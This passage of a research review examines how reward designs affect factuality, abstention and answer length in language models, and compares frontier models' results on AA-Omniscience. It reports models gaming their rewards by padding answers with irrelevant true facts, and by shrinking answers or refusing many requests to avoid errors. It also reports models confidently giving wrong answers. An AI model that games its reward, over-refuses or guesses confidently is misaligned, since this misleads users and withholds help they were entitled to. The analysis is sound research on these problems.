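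A small added component read the models' confidence from their internal activity before they answered, so the models did not have to write it as text. At the start of training, this component was the main limit on performance, and fewer than half of the easy questions passed the threshold. Confidence that a model writes itself is harder to protect from slow learning, because the probability of choosing a number token can shrink towards zero, just as the probability of answering can. A model that almost never writes high numbers would therefore learn slowly to write them. Che and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice because language models usually start out overconfident.

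Developers also need to reward accurate confidence over its whole range, even below the threshold for answering, where the program will withhold its answer whether its confidence is 20% or 60%. When Che and colleagues made the confidence reward constant below the threshold in a simulation, the region without feedback returned. The simulated model's confidence settled almost exactly at the threshold, and its decisions about what to answer did not improve and often got worse.

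## Rewards for long answers: checking claims against retrieved documents

Rewards for abstaining or for stated confidence treat a response as one answer that is right, wrong or withheld. A biography may contain thirty claims, some true and some false, so a model writing one can do more than answer or decline. It can drop doubtful claims, add safe ones or drift to an easier subject, and the design of the reward determines which of these raise its score.

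### Scoring a biography

Suppose a user asks about the life of an obscure nineteenth-century surveyor. The table scores five hypothetical answers by the share of their claims that are true, by the number of true claims, and by an all-or-nothing rule that gives a point only if the answer has no errors.

| Answer | True claims | False claims | Share true | Number true | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
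| Detailed but unreliable | 12 | 8 | 60% | 12 | 0 |
| Careful, one mistake | 9 | 1 | 90% | 9 | 0 |
| Careful, no mistakes | 9 | 0 | 100% | 9 | 1 |
| One safe sentence | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| One line on the surveyor, then facts about surveying | 30 | 0 | 100% | 30 | 1 |

The third answer is probably the most useful, but the single sentence does just as well on two of the three scores, and the padded answer does at least as well on all three.

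The scores also differ in when they reward an extra claim. An extra claim raises the expected number of true claims if it has any chance of being true, but it raises the expected share of true claims only if its probability of being true is higher than the expected share so far. It can never raise the chance that the whole answer is free of errors. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, an answer with five claims is error-free 59% of the time and one with 20 claims only 12% of the time.

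### The binary retrieval-augmented reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* proposes an all-or-nothing reward based on a lenient check. The researchers searched the web in advance for each training prompt and stored up to ten pages. During training, a program picks the eight most relevant passages, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, compares the response with them. The reward is 1 if Qwen3-32B finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

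The check ignores omissions, as well as claims that the passages don't mention. A biography therefore loses the point for a birth year that contradicts the documents, but not for an invented anecdote that they neither confirm nor rule out. The advantage is that the model doesn't lose its reward for a true claim just because the search missed the evidence.

The table compares this reward with a graded one, the share of claims that a program called VeriScore finds support for. Both trained Qwen3-8B.

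| | Original | Graded reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| False claims about varied, often obscure topics | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Score on AlpacaEval (judged helpfulness) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten tests of other skills | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The binary reward cut the average rate of false claims in the first two rows from 61.9% to 37.5%, a relative reduction of 39.3%. The graded reward came within about three points of that, although the gap was nine points for the smaller Qwen3-4B. The two rewards differed more in how helpful the answers remained. Mathematics and coding scores hardly changed with either reward.

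The trained model wrote much shorter biographies, with 13.6 claims on average instead of 30.0. But the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in false claims.

This selectivity depended on the KL penalty. When the penalty's weight β was 0.001, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The claim in the paper's plain-language summary that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers" is true only when the penalty is strong enough.

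*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* also gives a theoretical reason why other skills survive. In the formula for the optimal RLHF policy, each response's original probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). Error-free responses all get the same reward, so their probabilities relative to each other stay the same, whatever their style.

Even this ideal policy would write shorter answers, because short answers are more often free of errors. If the original model wrote five-claim and 20-claim biographies equally often, and each claim had a 90% chance of being true, 83% of the error-free biographies would have five claims.

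Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found less benefit in a later comparison, *Only Say What You Know*. They trained several models with each reward and scored them on a measure that combines the share of claims that are true with the number of true claims. Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 before training, 65.8 with the binary reward and 65.2 with the graded one. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. Qwen's score would have risen if it had dropped false claims and kept true ones, so the measure can't explain its lack of improvement.

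### Why the model did not always say "I don't know"

On short questions, the binary reward gave "I don't know" the same full point as a correct answer, so a model would need 100% confidence for answering to match the expected reward of declining. Godin and colleagues' graph agent declined every question under equal rewards, but Qwen3-8B did not. The table shows its results on PopQA, a set of factual questions about well-known and obscure subjects, and on GPQA. The shares of correct answers are calculated from the reported errors and precision.

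| | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Abstained | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |
| Precision | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |

The researchers attribute this to the moderate KL penalty, which discourages large changes to the model. They argue that the model can raise its reward with the least change by keeping the answers it is confident about and abstaining on the rest. The results support part of this explanation. Per 100 PopQA questions, the model abstained on 47 more but gave only 2.4 fewer correct answers. When the researchers required an answer to every question, its accuracy was the same as before training, so training had not erased its knowledge.

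However, the KL penalty is far too small to make the remaining answers worthwhile. The trained model earned 0.73 points per PopQA question, while constant abstention would have earned 1. For a model that originally abstained 8.4% of the time, switching to constant abstention incurs a penalty of β × log(1 / 0.084), or 0.007 points at β = 0.003. Even on a question where the original model would abstain once in a million attempts, the penalty is only 0.04 points, so answering would be worthwhile only above about 96% confidence. Only 40% of the trained model's remaining PopQA answers were correct.

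The theory about error-free responses does not fit these results exactly either. Correct answers became less common on both tests, which could not happen if, on every question, errors became rarer while correct answers and abstentions kept their relative probabilities.

A more likely explanation is that training stopped well before reaching the best policy. A correct answer and an abstention to the same question have the same advantage, so training doesn't directly favor one over the other. Abstentions become more likely mainly where errors are common, and Qwen, unlike the graph agent, rarely abstained at the start. This balance may not last. One of Che and colleagues' conditions for collapse is that answering earns less reward on average than abstaining, which is true here at any accuracy below 100%. Longer training would test whether Qwen keeps answering.

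### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to reward a good long answer more directly. Their reward, developed at Meta, is

R = F / (T + 1) + d × log(1 + F) + m × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, 0 if not)

where T is the number of claims, F is the number that VeriScore finds support for, and d and m are weights for detail and relevance. A response in the wrong format earns −1.

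The extra 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero and also discourages very short answers. In the surveyor example, the single safe sentence earns 0.50 from this term, the careful answer without mistakes earns 0.90 and the padded answer earns 0.97. Padding is therefore the main risk. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

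The judge's preference is meant to prevent this. If the judge prefers only the careful answer and m is 0.1, the careful answer scores 1.00 and the padded answer 0.97 without the detail term. Adding that term with d at 0.1 raises the scores to 1.23 and 1.31, so the padded answer wins. Training Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar pattern, averaged here over six tests.

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred over original |
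|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (d = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (d = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (d = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail without relevance produced the highest share of supported claims but the least preferred answers, because the model added general statements that had little to do with the question. Chen and colleagues chose the version that rewarded only precision and relevance as their main model, so its 23% increase in supported claims came without an explicit reward for detail.

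The original VeriScore took about two minutes per response, which is too slow for this kind of training. Running the steps in parallel on 32 GPUs cut this to under five seconds.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, could not reproduce the gains. The share of supported claims in biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell. This is weak evidence against the method at full scale, because they used a tenth of the original training steps and updated only a small set of added parameters. They also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the trained model's biographies. This filler shows a flaw in the reward, but the reward may not have caused it, because filler was about as common with other training methods.

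The same study compared five factuality methods on one starting model and found no substantial improvement from any. A method called FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4%, but its answers contained only 0.6 claims on average.

### One model for short and long answers

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Peking University and Xiaomi combined short-form and long-form questions in one training run. For short-form questions, a correct answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1, a wrong answer 0 and an answer in the wrong format −0.2. Answering in the right format therefore had a higher expected reward than refusing when the chance of being correct was above 10%.

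Qwen3-4B came close to following this rule on SimpleQA. After training, it attempted about 15% of the questions, down from 73%, and 12% of its attempts were correct, up from less than 4%. On TriviaQA, where it was more accurate before training, wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and correct ones rose from 33.7% to 45.4%.

For long answers, the reward was 1 if the documents supported every claim and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for garbled text and up to 0.2 for thin content. This check is stricter than the one in the binary retrieval-augmented reward because it counts an unsupported claim as an error even if nothing contradicts it. The researchers also removed the KL penalty.

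The penalty for thin content is too small to offset the advantage of brevity. If each claim has a 90% chance of passing, a rich answer with ten claims earns 0.35 on average, while a thin answer with two claims earns 0.61 (0.81 minus the 0.20 penalty). The table shows how Qwen3-4B changed, with the last column calculated from the number of claims and their accuracy.

| Test | Answers with no errors | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer |
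|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document (FACTS Grounding) | 47.1% → 79.4% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Biographies from memory (FActScore) | 5.0% → 44.2% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Other questions from memory (LongFact) | 38.0% → 73.0% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |

On the first and last tests, the model removed a lot of correct information along with the errors. It also learned to refuse about 30% of the biography requests, and in the first column a refusal counts as an answer with no errors.

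The team tried two other ways to discourage brevity. In the first, a judge compared how informative each answer was with the original model's answer, but this did not increase the number of claims. The team suspects that the judge preferred the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors. The second method rewarded the number of claims directly. It made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

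They also compared the binary score with a graded one, the share of supported claims. The graded score did slightly better on claim accuracy, and the two differed less in the share of error-free answers. The binary reward's advantage in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* may therefore depend on that paper's lenient check and KL penalty.

The refusals were also unreliable. In one experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the test prompts omitted this instruction, the model no longer recognized any unanswerable questions.

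### Rubrics for what an answer should contain

None of these rewards specifies which facts matter. A follow-up, *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gave each question its own rubric. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each listed required and optional points, and a third model merged the lists. An answer earns up to 0.8 for covering the required points and, once it covers all of them, up to 0.2 more for optional points. In the surveyor example, pages of facts about surveying in general would earn little or nothing.

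The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with several combinations. "Grounding" is 1 if an answer has no unsupported sentences and 0 otherwise.

| Reward | Fully grounded answers | Rubric coverage | Claims per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Grounding only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Grounding, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
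| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| 0.5 × grounding + 0.4 × rubric + 0.1 × relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |

Rewarding only grounding led the model to produce less information, and rewarding only coverage led it to produce more unsupported claims. Training with the weighted sum improved on the original model on every measure. It also improved the first two measures for a second model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

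The summed reward still penalizes a single error heavily. An answer with one unsupported sentence earns 0.5 even if it covers every point and the judge prefers it. A fully grounded answer that covers nothing on the rubric earns the same. The averages also obscure a drop in Qwen's share of fully grounded answers, from about 10% to below 1% with every reward, on biographies written from memory, where a rubric can specify which facts to include but doesn't provide them.

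*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this mismatch by basing its reward on facts the original model could already state correctly. During training, it uses a checklist and a trained truthfulness scorer instead of web searches, which also reduces the computation needed for the reward.

### A threshold for each claim

The break-even rule can also apply to single claims. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, had a model list its claims with a confidence for each, and rewarded the list with

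R = Σ (z − 0.6)

where z is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A true claim adds 0.4 and a false one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim is worthwhile only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. If the list fails checks of format, relevance and other basic requirements, the whole response earns −1.

For the surveyor, the careful answer without mistakes would score 3.6, the one with a single mistake 3.0, the safe sentence 0.4, and the detailed but unreliable answer 0. The padded answer would score 12 without the relevance check and −1 with it. This is the only reward here that ranks the five answers sensibly without a reference answer or rubric, but it needs the relevance check to do so.

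After the full training, 65.9% of the claims in biographies were true, compared with 45.7% for the original model and 47.1% for a model trained with Meta's reward. Most of the improvement came before training with the claim reward, which raised the figure from 64.7% to 65.9%. An earlier stage had taught the model to lower its confidence in false claims and raise it in true ones. When the model is in use, a program can remove claims whose confidence is below a chosen threshold, much as RLCR allows for whole answers.

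### Errors by the checker

All of these rewards depend on an automatic judgment of what is true. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims independently and compared their labels with VeriScore's. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore's labels were correct for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Both people therefore considered about a third of these rejected claims supported.

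A checker that wrongly rejects true claims can teach a model to write shorter answers, even if the model makes no mistakes. If a strict checker rejects 5% of true claims, an answer whose claims are all true passes an all-or-nothing test 77% of the time with five claims and 36% of the time with 20. Penalizing only claims that the documents contradict reduces this problem but lets more invented claims through. Wang and colleagues found that training with a stricter judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gave better results than training with Gemini Flash.

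The choice of documents can affect the score more than the training does. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. Even with the same documents, two runs of VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the responses.

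*Thomson* (2026) describes a narrower check for research reports that cite their sources. A program compares each claim only with the citations in the same paragraph and marks claims in paragraphs without citations as uncited. A claim also passes if it follows from others that have already passed, so a report can draw a conclusion that no single source states.

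## Two frontier models with opposite habits: Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4

Researchers who train small models usually publish the rewards they used. Outsiders can measure how often a large commercial model is right, is wrong or declines to answer, but it is harder for them to establish what reward led to that behavior. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, and attempted nearly all of them, while Google's Gemini 4 models rarely gave a wrong answer when they lacked the right one.

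### How the test works

Jackson and colleagues built the original 6,000 questions with an agent that ran on GPT-5. The agent took facts from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and turned each into a question with one short answer. It then revised or dropped ambiguous questions. For example, it changed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to one about a Privy Council case from 2020. The models answer from memory, without search or documents.

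Another language model grades each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. The grader's instructions count a guess as not attempted if the model says it is unsure. In their example, a model says it doesn't know who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is the right answer, but the response neither earns nor loses a point.

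Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had previously published and others that had become too easy, corrected faulty questions, and added new ones. It warns against comparing scores between versions. When version 1.1 appeared, the average difference between 86 models' scores on the public and private questions was only 0.2 points. If a later model does much better on the public questions, its developer may have trained it on them.

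### What the published figures imply

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks three settings of Fable 5.2 first, second and third on both accuracy and net score. The settings differ in effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Accuracy minus net score gives the share of wrong answers, from which the rest of the table is calculated.

| Effort | Correct | Net score | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
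|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% | 9% | 59% |
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% | 10% | 57% |

Because the published figures are whole numbers, the true hallucination rate at maximum effort could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) and Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) had the lowest hallucination rates, about 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, came third at 8%, so a low hallucination rate does not mean that a model has wide knowledge.

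The written standings list only the top three models on each measure, and Argon is not among them for accuracy. Its accuracy can be at most about 66%, because its hallucination rate is 4% and a net score above 64 would have put it in the top three. The next table compares Fable 5.2's scores at three error penalties with Argon's at three possible accuracies.

| | Correct | Wrong | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 | Argon overtakes Fable at |
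|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 | – |
| Argon, if 40% accurate | 40% | 2.4% | 38 | 33 | 18 | λ = 4.1 |
| Argon, if 50% accurate | 50% | 2.0% | 48 | 44 | 32 | λ = 2.9 |
| Argon, if 60% accurate | 60% | 1.6% | 58 | 55 | 46 | λ = 1.8 |

The missing figure hardly affects two of the three comparisons. Fable wins at λ = 1, and Argon wins at λ = 9 as long as it answers more than about 5% of questions correctly. At λ = 3, Argon needs an accuracy of about 49% to win.

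Fable's score falls to zero at a penalty of about 6.6. That penalty corresponds to a break-even confidence of 87%, which is also Fable's precision. Above it, a program that declined every question would score higher than Fable, even though Fable answers almost four in five questions correctly.

These scores apply the penalties after the models have answered. In the prompt published with the first version, Jackson and colleagues tell models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but they don't specify a penalty. The experiments with open rubrics suggest that a model told it loses nine points for an error would decline more often, though probably not often enough. The table therefore shows which habit suits which use, but not how well either model would adapt to stated penalties.

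The realistic penalty also depends on what happens after the model declines. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with less knowledge but a low hallucination rate may suit systems with search tools, because the system can run a search when the model says it doesn't know. If the model gives a wrong answer from memory instead, the system has no signal that a search is needed.

### Three models with the same net score

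The models can be compared on the first version of the test, where Argon's accuracy is known. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports September results for Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) had tested Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, earlier that month. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from each model's accuracy and hallucination rate.

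| Model, first version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 7.5% | 15% | 42 | 28 | −18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 51% | 43 | 6 | −108 |
| Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 | −4 | −147 |

At λ = 1, the three models are practically tied. At λ = 3, Argon is far ahead, and Fable 5.1 does worse than a program that never answers. At λ = 9, all three models do worse than that program, though rounding leaves the last column uncertain by about three points. A net score with a fixed penalty of 1 can hide differences that would matter a great deal to a doctor or a lawyer.

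Argon's caution seems to have been fairly selective. Its accuracy was 5 points below that of Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but it answered only 7.5% of the questions wrongly. The older model answered about a fifth wrongly, judging by the net score that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June. Per 100 questions, Argon therefore gave up about 5 correct answers and avoided more than 10 wrong ones. This is only a rough guide to how well Argon chose what to decline, because the two models may also differ in what they know.

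Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4% between the two versions of the test, but this may not mean the model improved. Artificial Analysis changed the questions, and the grader differs from the one in the original paper. Google may also have changed the model, which was available only to selected users in September. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its general release on October 13.

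### What the headline ranking rewards

Developers who care about rankings may pay less attention to the net score than to the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one number. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in this index as two separate parts. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. A model can therefore earn up to

10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

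points from the test. Fable 5.2 earns about 10.0 of the 15 points, and Argon would earn 9.8 if its accuracy were 50%. A program that declined everything would earn 5. Unlike a ranking by accuracy alone, this formula gives credit for abstaining.

It can also penalize a model for answering more questions correctly. Suppose Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question in every 100, each one it had previously declined, and made no new errors. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%. But its hallucination rate would also rise, from 57% to 60%, because its 12 wrong answers would be divided by the 20 questions it didn't answer correctly instead of 21. That increase would lower Fable's score slightly more than the accuracy gain raised it. The net score, by contrast, would rise from 67 to 68.

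### What the companies have said about training

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists reinforcement learning data and human-preference data among the material used after pretraining for that older model. This is compatible with almost any treatment of "I don't know", from the same score as a wrong answer to a generous reward.

According to Kili Technology, a company that sells training data, Google reported that Gemma 4, a separate family of its models, became more factual when it added training examples that encourage hedging, refusal and attribution to the supplied text. The examples were used in instruction tuning, in which a model learns from sample responses. They show that Google has deliberately taught some of its models to decline, but not that it rewarded declining in reinforcement learning or trained Gemini 4 in the same way.

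OpenAI has criticized leaderboards that reward lucky guesses, but that criticism does not show what reward GPT-6 Astra received for abstaining during training.

The test results for Claude Fable 5.2 describe only the model's behavior. Different rewards could have produced the same results, so the results don't show that Anthropic rewards only right answers or that Google penalizes errors heavily.

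### Why a habit does not reveal a reward

A model can have a high hallucination rate even if its reward penalizes errors. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on 70 questions and a 60% chance on the other 30. With an error penalty of 1, the break-even confidence is 50%, so the best policy is to answer everything. On average, the model would get 84.5 questions right and 15.5 wrong, for a net score of 69. Its hallucination rate would be 100%, as for any model that never declines. Fable 5.2's 57% rate could reflect a sensible threshold in a model that knows a lot, or a tendency to guess. Data on its confidence on each question would help distinguish the two.

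How much a model knows depends partly on its size. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models had higher accuracy, but not consistently lower hallucination rates. Two companies could therefore use the same reward and get quite different shares of right, wrong and missing answers.

A reward's effect also depends on the starting model. Jha and colleagues' small models declined at very different rates under the same reward, depending on their earlier training. Training on examples like those used for Gemma 4 could make a model cautious even without a reward for abstaining.

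How a model is run can also change the results. The test's prompt encourages models to admit ignorance, and some may follow that instruction more closely than others. Fable 5.2's share of wrong answers stayed at 12% or 13% between the high and maximum effort settings, but this comparison leaves out the lower settings.

Some answers credited to Fable may come from a different Claude model, because Artificial Analysis tests Fable with Anthropic's fallback, which reroutes requests flagged by safety checks. For Fable 5, Artificial Analysis recorded fallback in about 8% of tasks across the Intelligence Index, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. For Fable 5.1, the fallback models produced about 4% of the output. These shares are too small to explain the gap between Fable and Gemini, but fallback could shift a hallucination rate based on only a fifth of the questions.

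Both habits can change between models from the same company. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and OpenAI's and xAI's high rankings mainly to accuracy. By September 2026, Fable 5.1 was attempting 93.4% of the questions. Its hallucination rate was 9 points higher than Fable 5's, which offset a small gain in accuracy and left the net score unchanged. A change in the reward, new data or a different starting model could have caused this. Separating these causes would require training copies of the same model with different rewards, as researchers have done with much smaller models.
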